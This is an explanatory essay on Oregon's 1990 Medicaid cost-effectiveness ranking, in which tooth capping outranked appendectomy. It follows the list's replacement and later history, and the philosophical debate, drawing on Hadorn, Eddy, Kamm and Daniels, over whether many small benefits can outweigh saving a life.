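# Oregon's 1990 Medicaid list, tooth capping and appendectomy, and the debate over aggregating small benefits

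## How Oregon ranked treatments in 1990

In 1990 a state commission in Oregon ranked medical treatments by their cost per unit of expected health benefit. The state planned to use the ranking to decide which treatments to cover for its poorest residents. Capping a decayed or exposed tooth ranked above appendectomy, the removal of an inflamed appendix, although appendectomy saves lives and capping relieves pain and keeps a tooth working. The commission soon replaced this ranking with one based on a different method. Philosophers and health economists still use the comparison to discuss whether many small benefits can together outweigh saving a life.

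### Medicaid and the law of 1989

Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for poor people in the United States. The federal government and the states share the cost, and each state runs its own programme under federal rules. In the 1980s, poverty alone did not qualify a person for it. Most applicants had to fall into a category named in federal law, such as families on welfare with dependent children, and in Oregon those families generally needed incomes below half the federal poverty level. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described these rules in a 1992 evaluation of Oregon's plan, which Terdal (2024), a health consumer advocate, later submitted to the state legislature in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*. According to Bodenheimer (1997), in *The Oregon Health Plan*, only 57 percent of Oregonians under the poverty level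 were eligible. The state estimated that between 400,000 and 450,000 residents, about 16 percent, had no health insurance.

In 1987 the legislature, short of money, stopped Medicaid funding for most organ transplants. It meant to spend the savings on other needs such as prenatal care, and few people noticed at first, as the Associated Press recalled in *Oregon debates medical rationing* (1990). Then Coby Howard, a seven-year-old on Medicaid with leukaemia, needed a bone marrow transplant that the programme no longer covered. Coby died that December while the family was still trying to raise the money. Perry and Hotze (2011) write in *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services* that the news coverage made clear what it meant to refuse a treatment that a patient needed.

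John Kitzhaber, an emergency physician and president of the state senate, drew a different lesson from the case than advocates of transplants did. He argued that the larger wrong was that thousands of poor Oregonians could not get even basic care. A legislature that wants to spend less on Medicaid can remove people from the programme, pay doctors and hospitals less, or cover fewer services. Bodenheimer reports that Kitzhaber thought the first option the worst and feared that the second would drive away doctors, many of whom already refused Medicaid patients because of the low fees. The remaining option was to cover fewer services.

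The legislature adopted this approach in 1989 through three linked bills. One opened Medicaid to every legal resident with an income below the federal poverty level, which the state expected to add about 120,600 people by the programme's fifth year. The other two dealt with people whom private insurers rejected because of existing illness and with workers whose employers offered no insurance. To pay for the Medicaid expansion, the state would cover fewer services for each person. If money ran short, it would drop the lowest-ranked services rather than cut enrolment or payment rates. Oregon still needed federal permission because the plan departed from ordinary Medicaid rules and relied on federal money.

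A new Health Services Commission did the ranking. Its eleven members were five physicians, a public health nurse, a social worker, and four representatives of consumers and purchasers of care. Legislators would choose how much to spend but could not change the order. The instructions, which Kitzhaber quotes in *The Oregon Health Plan*, called for a list of services "from the most important to the least important," but the commission's first method measured something rather different from importance.

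### The method

The commission began by defining each entry on its list as a condition-treatment pair, meaning a given treatment for a given illness, such as appendectomy for appendicitis. "Surgery" is too broad a heading, since the same operation may save one patient and do little for another. DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked for the state on the project, describe in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* how the commission built these pairs from the standard codes that American hospitals use to record diagnoses and procedures. The codes allow many thousands of combinations, which the commission merged into a much smaller number of entries.

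For each pair, the commission then needed to know what happens to patients with and without the treatment. Published studies answered this for only a minority of treatments, so the commission turned to panels of clinicians, of which there were 54 according to *The Oregon Plan* (Hans and Hall, 1992). The panels estimated how likely a patient was to end up in each of several states of health, first with treatment and then without it. The Medicaid agency, hospitals and other providers supplied the costs.

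Comparing a toothache with death requires a common scale. Oregon adapted the Quality of Well-Being scale, which Robert Kaplan and colleagues in California had developed. The scale runs from 0 for dead to 1 for healthy. A person starts at 1 and loses points for a symptom and for limits on mobility, physical activity and social activity. The Office of Technology Assessment (1992), in *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, gives the example of someone with a bad cough who spends most of the day in bed and cannot work, but can still wash and dress. The scale subtracts 0.257 for the cough, 0.077 for the confinement to bed and 0.061 for the lost work, which leaves a score of 0.605 for that day.

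Those deductions came from interviews with 866 residents of the San Diego area in 1974 and 1975. Oregon wanted the views of its own citizens, so in early 1990 the survey centre at Oregon State University telephoned people at random. The centre made about 4,500 calls to complete 1,001 interviews of 30 to 40 minutes each. Respondents rated six limits on daily functioning and 23 symptoms from 0, "as bad as death", to 100, good health. Interviewers told them to assume that each problem was permanent and their only one. The answers were not far from California's on at least one common complaint. Baker (1999), in *Cost-Effectiveness Articles*, a set of lecture notes, reports a value of 0.747 for a year of chronic pain, stiffness or weakness, where the California deduction gives 0.701.

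The respondents judged how bad it would be to live in a given health state. Nobody asked them how many people with toothache Oregon should treat before it treats one person with appendicitis, and that number came from the arithmetic instead.

The arithmetic had two steps. First the commission multiplied the score of each possible outcome by its probability and added up the results, once for treated patients and once for untreated ones. The difference between the two totals is the expected gain in quality of life. Then it multiplied the gain by the number of years for which the benefit lasts, and divided the cost by the product:

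**Cost-effectiveness ratio = C ÷ [(Q₁ − Q₀) × D]**

Here C is the cost of the treatment, Q₁ the expected score with treatment, Q₀ the expected score without it, and D the duration of the benefit in years. The quantity in square brackets is a number of quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, or a longer time in worse health that the scale scores as equal to it. Raising someone's score by 0.1 for ten years produces one QALY, and so does giving someone a single extra year of perfect health. The ratio is a price in dollars per QALY, and a lower price means a higher rank. (Writers on Oregon also call it a cost-benefit or cost-utility ratio.)

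Baker points out that Oregon left out two refinements economists often include. It did not subtract the future medical bills a treatment might save, and it did not discount future health, so a year of health four decades away counted as much as a year of health now.

Once it had priced every pair, the commission could sort the list from the lowest cost per QALY to the highest. The state would then estimate its yearly spending on each entry and add up these amounts from the top of the list. It would draw a line where the total reached the sum the legislature was willing to spend. Medicaid would pay for everything above the line and nothing below it. The case for this procedure is that it gets the most health out of a fixed budget, because a dollar moved from an entry above the line to one below it would buy a smaller fraction of a QALY.

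The ranking that became notorious was the formula's output. The commission had also held dozens of public meetings about what Oregonians valued in health care, and planned to weigh those values against the computer's results before issuing a final report.

Accounts differ on when the list appeared and how long it was. The Associated Press reported on 4 May 1990 that the commission had finished the printout that week, after an all-night computer run, and Perry and Hotze cite a front-page story in the *Oregonian* of 2 May. The philosopher Norman Daniels dates the release to June 1990, and Hans and Hall date it to September. Early May is the best date for the list's first appearance because the newspaper stories were published that week, though the commission may have issued it more formally later. The Associated Press wrote of 3,000 procedures, and Perry and Hotze of about 2,000. Baker gives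 about 1,600, following a 1991 paper by the physician and health policy analyst David Eddy. Eddy's figure is probably the closest to the number of ranked entries, because it comes from a description of how the commission merged the codes.

### Tooth capping and appendectomy

Eddy used appendectomy to illustrate the formula, and Baker's account of the paper gives its ratio as 122 dollars per QALY, which is very cheap. By comparison, Eddy's study of cervical cancer screening, which Baker also covers, implies that testing women every four years costs about 1,028 dollars per year of life gained, without discounting the years. Daniels, in *Distributive Justice and the Use of Summary Measures of Population Health Status*, puts the price of an appendectomy at about 4,000 dollars, many times the price of a cap. Dividing this price by the ratio gives about 33 QALYs per appendectomy. However, the two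 figures come from separate accounts, and Oregon may have entered a higher price and a longer benefit, which would give the same ratio.

The example below shows how a tooth cap could rank above an appendectomy. **Its figures are invented**, except for the 4,000 dollars and the California deduction of 0.170 for tooth pain, and the appendectomy column is set up to reproduce Eddy's ratio. In the example, 70 percent of patients with a damaged tooth will be in pain without a cap and 10 percent with one. Among patients with appendicitis, 83 percent will die without surgery and 1 percent with it, and all the others will recover fully.

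| | Tooth capping | Appendectomy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $50 | $4,000 |
| Expected score without treatment | 0.881 | 0.170 |
| Expected score with treatment | 0.983 | 0.990 |
| Expected gain | 0.102 | 0.820 |
| Years of benefit | 5 | 40 |
| QALYs per patient | 0.51 | 32.8 |
| Cost per QALY | $98 | $122 |

By the formula, one appendectomy produces as much health as 64 caps but costs as much as 80. Those 80 caps produce 40.8 QALYs, compared with 32.8 for the appendectomy, so the cap ranks higher. Hans and Hall explain that a high place on such a list means more health for each additional dollar, not that the treatment saves more lives or prevents more illness. The list therefore does not imply that a tooth matters more than a life, though the commission's instructions to rank services by importance invited that reading.

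The two entries are so close that their order depends heavily on the inputs. The cap would fall below the appendectomy if it cost 63 dollars instead of 50, or, just barely, if it lasted four years instead of five. The decision not to discount future benefits helped the appendectomy, because most of its benefit lies far in the future. A more orthodox calculation would have widened the gap. At the 5 percent annual rate that Eddy used in the screening study, the operation in the example would cost about 284 dollars per QALY and the cap about 113.

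The data Oregon used were rough. The California version of the scale has a single deduction for toothache, a runny nose, crooked teeth and wearing a hearing aid. Oregon gave each condition-treatment pair one average result, although the benefit of an operation varies with the patient's age and the extent of the disease, as Hans and Hall note of heart bypass surgery. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, in *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, compared the 1990 list with cost-effectiveness estimates from published economic studies. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.08, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Differences in method may explain some of the mismatch, but it is hard to treat any one entry's position as a reliable estimate of its cost-effectiveness.

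Better data might have put appendectomy back above tooth capping, but the method would still have relied on aggregation, the feature that interests philosophers. Aggregation means adding up benefits to different people, so that many small ones can outweigh a large one. The formula gives a QALY the same weight whoever receives it. In Daniels's comparison, a thousand QALYs spread over a thousand people count the same as a thousand concentrated on fifty. However slight its benefit, a treatment can rank above a life-saving operation if it is cheap enough.

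The ranking alone would not have denied anyone an appendectomy. Perry and Hotze describe the first list as "possibly covering tooth caps, but not surgery for emergent appendicitis". The "possibly" is needed because Medicaid would have paid for treatments above a funding line, so it would have covered caps and left appendicitis untreated only if that line fell between the two. The commission withdrew the list before the legislature had drawn any line, and a line there, at 122 dollars per QALY, would have meant that the money ran out among some very cheap treatments.

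Still, if the line falls there, the method implies that the state should pay for caps rather than appendectomies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 Medicaid patients need caps in a given year and that the budget runs out once the state has paid for them. The caps cost 50,000 dollars and produce 510 QALYs. The same money would pay for twelve appendectomies and prevent about ten deaths, but it would produce only about 400 QALYs.

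## Why the list was rejected and what replaced it

Few people defended the list of May 1990, and the commission did not try to. DiPrete and Coffman write that its rankings conflicted with the judgement of every commissioner, physicians and laypeople alike. Outside critics attacked the strangest entries. An article in The American Prospect complained that thumb-sucking and acute headaches ranked far above cystic fibrosis, that AIDS care came at the very bottom, and that childhood immunisations did not appear at all. The thumb-sucking entry was less silly than it sounds, because it probably meant treating teeth that thumb-sucking had pushed out of line. DiPrete and Coffman use that treatment as their own example of what went wrong.

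They think the list went wrong because very cheap, very effective treatments for minor conditions outranked moderately expensive, moderately effective treatments for grave ones. In their view, the formula measures how much it costs to remedy a condition but not how important it is to treat it. This is slightly unfair, because a gravely ill patient starts from a lower score and so has more to gain. But dividing by cost can outweigh that advantage. In an invented example, a 20-dollar treatment that adds 0.05 to a patient's score for four years costs 100 dollars per QALY, while a 20,000-dollar treatment that adds 0.3 for ten years costs about 6,700. The second treatment ranks far lower, even though it produces fifteen times as much health for the gravely ill patient who receives it.

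### Hadorn and the rule of rescue

In 1991 the physician David Hadorn argued in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that better figures would not have solved Oregon's problem, because cost-effectiveness analysis conflicts with the "rule of rescue". The bioethicist Albert Jonsen had coined that term in the 1980s for the duty people feel to save an endangered life whenever they can. Someone who feels this duty would fund an emergency appendectomy without asking what else the money could buy, but a cost-effectiveness ranking depends on that comparison. Hadorn called the conflict irreconcilable and thought the public would never accept a plan that ignored the rule.

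This claim about human psychology explains why the list could not survive, but leaves open whether people are right to feel as they do. A defender of the formula could reply that the feeling is a bias that harms other patients' health. Hadorn took the more practical position that a public programme needs public consent, so its designers have to accept human nature as it is.

Hadorn's alternative was to define necessary care without considering price. For each treatment, the state would specify the indications that make it necessary, meaning the clinical circumstances in which a patient stands to gain enough from it. *Oregon priority setting process*, a later book chapter by Hadorn, describes a model proposal in which the state keeps within its budget by changing the standard that treatments must meet, which widens or narrows coverage. The standard becomes stricter when less money is available,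 but a treatment's importance still does not depend on its price.

Such a scheme can also distinguish between patients with the same diagnosis, whereas Oregon used one average result for each condition-treatment pair. The Office of Technology Assessment, in *OTA Releases Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992), considered this averaging a fundamental problem for doctors applying the list to individual patients.

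Later writers often use "rule of rescue" more narrowly, to mean a preference for saving identifiable people over preventing deaths among people who can't be identified. Suppose one drug prevents one death among every 2,000 people who take it, and another treatment cures most patients with a deadly disease. The drug costs £20,000 per year of life saved and the cure costs £50,000. A health service that follows the narrower rule might buy the cure and refuse the drug. The best argument for doing so is that the drug hardly changes anyone's prospects. People cycle along busy roads to buy a newspaper, so they evidently accept tiny risks for small pleasures, and most would presumably accept a tiny risk to save a stranger's life.

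Opponents answer with the case of a trapped miner. If 1,000 people join the rescue, each runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, and on average one will die. If a million people join, the risk to each falls to 1 in 20,000, which almost anyone would accept, but about 50 will die to save one miner. Volunteers who knew the total might still choose to go, but the patients who go without the drug have not volunteered. The opponents conclude that a health service should save as many lives as its budget allows, at least until the public clearly tells it otherwise.

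This does not refute Hadorn's objection to the 1990 list. Hadorn did write about identified people in visible danger, but when a legislature decides which treatments to fund, next year's appendicitis patients are as anonymous as next year's dental patients. The miner argument is also about weighing deaths against other deaths, whereas Oregon was weighing appendectomies against relief from toothache.

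### Eddy's reply

David Eddy defended cost-effectiveness analysis in the same journal in October 1991. According to Baker's summary of the article, Eddy thought it odd to reject a ranking for being surprising, since people who already know which treatments matter most do not need the analysis.

Eddy also thought that some critics had overlooked prices. Caps for teeth with exposed pulp ranked close to surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a pregnancy outside the womb that can kill the woman. The state could cap 105 teeth for the price of one operation, but someone reading down the list naturally compares the operation with a single cap. It is much less obvious that one operation is worth more than relieving 105 people of toothache, though many people would still say it is.

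Eddy conceded that the data were poor. According to *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter to the journal about the article, Eddy attributed the failure partly to errors in the costs and imprecise definitions of the health states. Baker adds that the categories were too broad and that some estimates of outcomes and durations were wrong.

One entry illustrates how much such errors could matter. In the 1992 evaluation that Terdal submitted to the legislature, the Office of Technology Assessment applied the formula to surgery for chronic ear infections. The operation cost $1,500 and raised the expected score by 0.241 for 69 years, which comes to about $90 per QALY. Appendectomy came to $122. But much of the gain from ear surgery comes from one estimate by the clinicians, who put the chance of death within five years at 15 percent without surgery and 1 percent with it.

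That is very hard to believe of an ear infection, and the commission does not seem to have believed it either. Its rule was to call a condition fatal if at least 1 percent of untreated patients died, yet it classed this one as nonfatal. If the extra 14 percent survive, the ratio rises to somewhere between 135 and 215 dollars, depending on whether they still have ear trouble, and appendectomy moves ahead. The assumption that the benefit lasts for life matters even more. With the original gain and a benefit of ten years, the ratio would be about 620 dollars. (The estimates come from the commission's 1991 report, so the computer run of 1990 may have used slightly different ones.)

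Better data could therefore have reversed many close comparisons like the one between tooth capping and appendectomy. They would have had less effect on the ranking of expensive treatments for grave diseases, which was the commission's main complaint. In the invented example of the 20-dollar and 20,000-dollar treatments, the ratio between them would have to be wrong by a factor of 67 to reverse their order. Better data also would not have changed the method's reliance on aggregation.

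To address this part of the problem, Eddy proposed counting a benefit that the survey had missed. Most people are glad to know that a neighbour can get an emergency operation, and Eddy called this benefit to everyone else "vicarious utility". The commission could measure it with new survey questions and add it to the formula. Baker comments that the new questions seem even harder to answer than the old ones.

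The proposal is also a smaller concession to Hadorn than it appears. In the worked example of the previous section, one appendectomy produced as much health as 64 caps. If the public's satisfaction at each rescue were worth another 50 QALYs, the operation would equal about 162 caps, and its cost per QALY would fall from 122 dollars to 48. It would rank well above the cap, but 163 caps would still outweigh it. If the duty to rescue holds no matter how many teeth are at stake, no finite addition to the formula can represent it.

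### The 17 categories

By then the commission had already dropped the formula. On 1 May 1991 it issued a new list of 709 condition-treatment pairs, ranked mainly by the kind of benefit each treatment provides. According to the evaluation in Terdal's submission, the commissioners defined 17 categories of care, and each commissioner scored every category from 1 to 10 on its value to society, its value to a person who needs it, and how essential it was to a basic package of care. They compared, discussed and revised their scores, then moved some categories by consensus.

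| Rank | Category | Commission's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acute fatal conditions: treatment prevents death and brings full recovery | Essential |
| 2 | Maternity and most newborn care | Essential |
| 3 | Acute fatal conditions: treatment prevents death without full recovery | Essential |
| 4 | Preventive care for children | Essential |
| 5 | Chronic fatal conditions: treatment improves length and quality of life | Essential |
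| 6 | Reproductive services, such as contraception | Essential |
| 7 | Comfort care for the dying | Essential |
| 8 | Preventive dental care | Essential |
| 9 | Preventive care for adults, proven effective | Essential |
| 10 | Acute nonfatal conditions: treatment restores previous health | Very important |
| 11 | Chronic nonfatal conditions: a single treatment improves quality of life | Very important |
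| 12 | Acute nonfatal conditions: treatment does not restore previous health | Very important |
| 13 | Chronic nonfatal conditions: repeated treatment improves quality of life | Very important |
| 14 | Conditions that clear up on their own: treatment speeds recovery | Valuable to certain individuals |
| 15 | Infertility services | Valuable to certain individuals |
| 16 | Preventive care for adults, less effective | Valuable to certain individuals |
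| 17 | Any condition: treatment brings little or no improvement | Valuable to certain individuals |

Appendectomy is the commission's own example of category 1. A damaged tooth is not fatal, so capping it would normally belong in category 10 or below. Within each category, the commission ranked pairs by the expected gain in a patient's quality-of-life score, ignoring cost and how many years the gain would last. Up to this point, the commission did not have to calculate how many teeth the state could cap for the price of an appendectomy. The categories thus kept small benefits from adding up to outrank a life-saving treatment.

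The public had some influence on the order through 12 hearings and 47 community meetings, but the participants were not representative of the public. Bodenheimer reports that two thirds of the people at the community forums were health care providers and only 5 percent were Medicaid recipients.

The commissioners then went through the list line by line and moved the many pairs that seemed out of place. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013), the method in use before 2008 needed adjustment by hand in over 70 percent of cases. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the ranking ultimately depended on the commissioners' judgement, because nobody had enough data on outcomes to rank all of medicine scientifically.

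Writers disagree about whether cost still counted. Hadorn maintained that it played no part in the final list, and the later chapter describes it as "not directly considered". DiPrete and Coffman give cost a secondary role, and Baker writes that the commission used cost-effectiveness figures to rank pairs within each category. The detailed account in Terdal's submission resolves most of this disagreement. The ranking within categories used only the expected gain, so Hadorn is right about that rule and Baker is mistaken. In the line-by-line review, however, the commissioners did use cost and cost-benefit ratios, alongside professional judgement and their reading of community values, so DiPrete and Coffman are right about the finished list. It remains unclear how often cost was the reason for moving a pair.

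### The federal refusal and the start of the plan

In mid-1991 the legislature raised Medicaid spending by 10 percent and drew the line at number 587. *Oregon’s New Medical Plan Seeks to Ration Treatment*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the first treatment excluded was surgery for a slipped disc, at 588. Medicaid would also stop paying to treat colds and uncomplicated haemorrhoids, and would not pay for intensive efforts to save babies born before 23 weeks at under about 500 grams. It would offer patients with terminal cancer only comfort care. All but eight of the "essential" pairs and 224 of the 275 "very important" ones were above the line. State senators declined to accept the same limit for their own health insurance.

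Oregon asked for federal permission that August. Louis Sullivan, the federal health secretary, refused it on 3 August 1992. Terdal's submission reproduces the department's reasons. The department's lawyers found considerable evidence that Oregon had relied on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than a non-disabled person's, which conflicts with the Americans with Disabilities Act.

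The objections focused mainly on the telephone survey. People without a disability tend to rate life with it as worse than people who have it do, and the commission itself had found that respondents who had experienced a problem thought it less severe. Oregon's lawyers replied that the survey had only a limited effect on the ranking. The department cited the state's own statistics, which showed that replacing the survey results with a constant value of 0.5 would move more than 120 services at least 30 places, and one of them 161. It also objected that Oregon would cover liver transplants for cirrhosis unless alcohol had caused the disease.

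The objection to the survey applies in part to QALYs in general. If a scale scores life with a disability below 1, then saving a person who will remain disabled produces fewer QALYs than saving someone who will recover fully, no matter who supplies the scores. But not everyone believed that this objection was the government's real motive for rejecting the list. Bodenheimer calls the grounds "somewhat questionable" and reports a suspicion in Oregon that President Bush, who was running for re-election, did not want to be known as the "rationing president". The Office of Technology Assessment had judged the list as a whole, with the line at 587, neither irrational nor discriminatory.

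The commission removed the survey results and ranked everything again. DiPrete and Coffman recall that federal lawyers would accept only two factors, whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs, so the commissioners had to rely even more on their own judgement. Yet according to Bodenheimer, 85 percent of the items ended up in almost the same place, so the commissioners' judgement had probably shaped most of the earlier order too. The Clinton administration approved the plan in March 1993, and it began on 1 February 1994.

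The list rationed rather little. Bodenheimer found that treatments below the line accounted for about 10 percent of medical spending, and that most of them did little good. Federal officials had to approve any change to the line, and when the legislature wanted to cut seven items in 1997, they allowed three. The state strictly enforced the line only for the 13 percent of patients whose doctors it paid directly. For the rest, it paid managed-care plans 10 percent less, but the plans often covered treatments below the line anyway. Meanwhile, more than 100,000 people had joined Medicaid.

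### From 2006 to 2027

In 2006 the commission redesigned the ranking to favour prevention and the management of chronic disease, and the new list took effect in 2008. It has nine categories, with weights from 100 for maternity care down to 1 for care that makes little difference. Commissioners score each pair of condition and treatment for its effects on the patient and on other people, then multiply the total by the category's weight, the treatment's effectiveness and how often patients need it. They use cost only to break ties. The Health Services Commission explains in its *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List* that it never thought every service in one category mattered more than every service in the next. Appendectomy is now in the sixth category, with a weight of 40, while routine dental examinations are in the second, with a weight of 95. If the two were equally effective and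 equally needed, the examination would need only 42 percent as many points as the appendectomy to rank equally. The Oregon Health Authority reports that under 5 percent of the lines needed adjustment by hand.

Oregon's federal permission to deny care by rank ends on 1 January 2027. The Oregon Health Authority (2026) told legislators that the federal government set this date in 2022 and confirmed in January 2026 that the state could no longer refuse a treatment because it ranks below the funding line. In 2026 the state funded 470 of the list's 641 lines, and the cutoff had not moved since 2012. HB 4003, a bill to make state law match the federal decision, did not advance in the 2026 session, so the agency set out to make the change through its own rules and its Medicaid agreement with the federal government. Under a draft of the transition plan, *Notice of Intent* (Wilson, 2026), Oregon will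 keep the list as a guide to which treatments are medically necessary. Patients will keep their current coverage, and the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project* lists tension headaches and fibromyalgia among the conditions that Medicaid will newly cover. Wilson estimates that the added services will cost about 0.7 percent of what the state pays its managed-care plans.

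## How Kamm and Daniels treated the problem

Hadorn and Eddy argued about whether a public programme could accept a cost-effectiveness ranking. Two philosophers, Frances Kamm and Norman Daniels, asked whether it is fair to add up small benefits, as such a ranking does. Kamm used imaginary cases to examine this question in *Morality, Mortality* (1993), a book about why death is bad and whom to save from it. Daniels related those cases to Oregon, but doubted that a health commission could use principles drawn from them to decide what to fund.

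### Kamm's irrelevant utilities

Suppose A and B are both dying and there is only enough of a drug to save one of them. A needs slightly less than B, so saving A would leave enough to cure C's sore throat. Anyone who adds up benefits will save A, because saving a life and curing a sore throat does more good than saving a life alone. Kamm thinks this would be unjust to B, and that a lottery should give A and B equal chances. The law professor Glenn Cohen reports in *Rationing, Irrelevant Utilities, and Inter vs. Intrapersonal distribution* that she would give the same answer if the leftover drug could cure a million sore throats.

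Kamm calls this the principle of irrelevant utility. A utility, meaning any benefit, is irrelevant when it is so small compared with what is at stake that it should not influence the choice, however many people would receive it. If the leftover drug could save C's leg instead, the benefit would be relevant and might justify choosing A.

Her reason is that A and B each care a great deal about being the one who survives, and a lottery gives B an even chance of living. Taking that chance away for the sake of C's sore throat ignores how much more B stands to lose than C. If only totals mattered, the smallest extra benefit would decide the choice, since one life is saved either way. Fischer (1995), reviewing the book, notes that Kamm does not go as far as John Taurek, who denied that the number of lives at stake is a reason to save one group over another. Kamm thinks it is worse if more people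 die.

A benefit can be worth having and still be irrelevant to a particular choice. In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis and Fairness* (2015), Kamm imagines two people who need the same scarce drug to survive. For one of them, the drug would also restore a paralysed finger. A paralysed finger is worth treating, but she thinks it should not decide who lives. If the drug would also cure one patient's paraplegia, that might properly decide who gets it.

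These cases are about breaking a tie between two lives, which was not Oregon's situation, but the reasoning extends easily to it. If curing a million sore throats cannot justify taking away B's 50 percent chance of rescue, it can hardly justify leaving B to die when nobody else's life is at stake. Kamm does hold that one should save a young person's life rather than cure any number of sore throats.

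### The sacrifice test

This leaves the problem of distinguishing minor losses, such as a sore throat, from serious ones, such as the loss of a leg. One possible test is whether a person would have a duty to bear the loss to save a stranger. In *Why sore throats don’t aggregate against a life, but arms do*, the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve quotes Kamm's principle that anyone who is otherwise fine has a duty to suffer a minimal loss, such as a sore throat, to save another person's life. As long as each person has that duty, no number of such losses can outweigh the life.

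Voorhoeve explains the reasoning by considering one person's point of view at a time. C, who has a sore throat, may care more about C's own throat than about a stranger's, but ought to put the stranger's life first. So should everyone else with a sore throat, since each has the same thing at stake. The dying person agrees. An allocator who considers each viewpoint in turn therefore finds unanimous support for saving the life, and a millionth person with a sore throat is only one more who ought to agree.

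An arm is different, because nobody has a duty to give up an arm to save a stranger. Daniels reports that Kamm suggests losses of this size may be significant enough to add up against a life. Under the full test, losses could then add up against a life only if they were large enough that people had no duty to bear them.

The test gives a firm answer in Oregon's case if going without a cap means a few days of toothache or a lost tooth. Most people would agree that someone should put up with that to save a stranger from a fatal appendicitis. No number of caps could then outweigh one appendectomy, even if the state capped every damaged tooth rather than just the 80 that cost the same as one appendectomy in the worked example. This result doesn't depend on better prices or Eddy's "vicarious utility", because the test excludes tooth capping from the comparison.

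The answer is less certain if the toothache lasts five years, as in the worked example, because it is not obvious that anyone must endure pain that long for a stranger. But a dentist can usually pull a tooth that hurts, so the more realistic loss is a missing tooth, which seems to belong in the same category as a sore throat.

Kamm does not accept the whole test. Voorhoeve thought the second half would fit her outlook and that some passages in *Morality, Mortality* came close to it. Kamm's reply, *Bioethical Prescriptions* (2015), which has the same title as the book under discussion, points out that she considered this idea and argued against it in 1993. Someone may refuse to lose several fingers to save a stranger's life, but an impartial allocator should not weigh the fingers as their owner does. In a similar example from the fairness paper, a person may keep a medicine that will save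 one leg even if somebody else could use it to save two. If the medicine is public property, the official in charge should give it to the person who would otherwise lose both.

This seems right, and it doesn't affect the result about teeth, which needs only the half of the test that Kamm accepts. But it makes her view of larger losses hard to determine. In *Intricate Ethics* (2007) she denies that curing even 10,000 people of paraplegia can outweigh saving one life, which Voorhoeve finds absurd as guidance for a national health service. Yet Voorhoeve also quotes a passage in which she allows that large-scale decisions, such as which research to fund, might be different, and that many withered arms might then count against ten years of life for a few people. Oregon's list was a large-scale decision too, so it is unclear how she would rank its more serious non-fatal conditions. Later philosophers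 developed her idea into limited aggregation, the view that benefits may be added up only if each is large enough compared with the strongest competing claim. *On Limited Aggregation* cites the same chapters of the 1993 book.

### What Kamm wrote about Oregon

Daniels used Kamm's 1993 cases to analyse the Oregon list in a 1998 paper. Kamm discusses Oregon briefly in the fairness paper, while criticising Peter Singer, a philosopher who defends cost-effectiveness analysis, and refers readers to the second chapter of *Intricate Ethics* for more. Singer supposes that people would be indifferent between ten years of life with quadriplegia and five years without it. He infers that curing two people of quadriplegia is as good as saving one person's life, if all three would live for another ten years.

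Kamm applies the same reasoning to a damaged ankle that makes life 5 percent worse. Over ten years, each cure is worth half a year of healthy life, so curing 21 ankles would be better than saving someone who would live for ten more years. She suggests that such reasoning may have led Oregon to plan to "cap many people's teeth rather than save a few people's lives". Her wording overstates what happened, since the ranking never took effect, but it describes the method fairly. With the California deduction of 0.170 for tooth pain, relieving six people of toothache for ten years produces 10.2 QALYs, slightly more than the 10 from saving one person for ten years in full health, even before cost is considered.

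Kamm objects that a trade-off within one person's life differs from a trade-off between people. Someone who gives up years of life to avoid a disability gets the benefit, but when a state makes that exchange, one person loses the years and others benefit. Oregon's telephone survey asked at most about trade-offs within a life, and the commission used the answers to make trade-offs between people.

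Kamm also imagines a crowd of people with mild headaches, none of them especially compassionate. Each would give up the price of an aspirin, but no more, to save someone with appendicitis. If there are enough of them, their headaches add up to more harm than the death. Kamm doubts that any of them would withdraw the money on learning this, and calls it a "bizarre mistake of reason" to treat many small losses as if one person had suffered a very large one. A defender of aggregation could reply that each donor decides about only one headache, while a health service is responsible for all of them.

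Cohen reports a practical difficulty raised by the economist and philosopher John Broome. Britain's National Health Service provides millions of painkillers for headaches, and with a fixed budget this presumably means that someone dies who could have been saved. Taken strictly, Kamm's principle would require Oregon to pay for every available life-saving treatment, however expensive, before capping any teeth. The 1991 plan did not go that far, since it covered preventive dental care but not liver transplants for alcoholic cirrhosis.

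Cohen adds that a person could sensibly buy health insurance that covered painkillers but not an expensive transplant, and asks why a public programme should be different. Kamm accepts that people may run tiny risks of death for small benefits, as they do when they take aspirin, even though in a large population someone will die as a result. But she thinks this does not settle what others owe to a particular person who is dying now and could still be saved. Her argument is persuasive when a patient already needs treatment, but less so when a budget is being set, because next year's appendicitis patients are not yet ill. Each person now faces only a risk of the disease, so comparing people one at a time no longer means weighing a certain death against a toothache.

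### Daniels's unsolved problems

In *Rationing fairly*, first published in 1993, Daniels (1996) describes health planners and legislators asking bioethicists what justice requires. He thought bioethicists were not yet ready to help. He named four general rationing problems that nobody knew how to solve and illustrated them with Oregon's plan. Rationing is hard partly because care, unlike money, does not divide neatly. Half an operation helps no one, so some patients get what they need while others with a good claim go without.

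The 1998 paper sets out three of these problems in detail. One is how much priority to give the sickest patients. A health plan that can afford only one of two new treatments may have to choose between helping sicker patients and producing a larger health benefit for patients who are less sick. When Daniels and others put such cases to students and health professionals, a few always favoured the sickest patients and a few always favoured the larger benefit. Most would give up some benefit to help the sickest, but they differed widely over how much.

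Another problem is whether to aim for the best outcome or give everyone a fair chance. Alice and Betty both need a heart transplant, but only one heart is available. Alice would live for two years with it and Betty for twenty. Giving it to Betty produces more years of life, but Alice can reasonably ask why she should give up her only chance. The philosopher Dan Brock proposed a lottery weighted by benefit, which would give Alice about one chance in eleven.

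Daniels uses Oregon to illustrate the aggregation problem of when modest benefits to many people should outweigh larger benefits to a few. This problem is easily confused with the question of priority, because the few are often the sickest. Kamm separates the two with a case in which all the patients have the same disability, and a health service can either cure one of them completely or give each of a great many a barely noticeable improvement. Nobody starts out worse off than anyone else, yet choosing the cure still seems reasonable.

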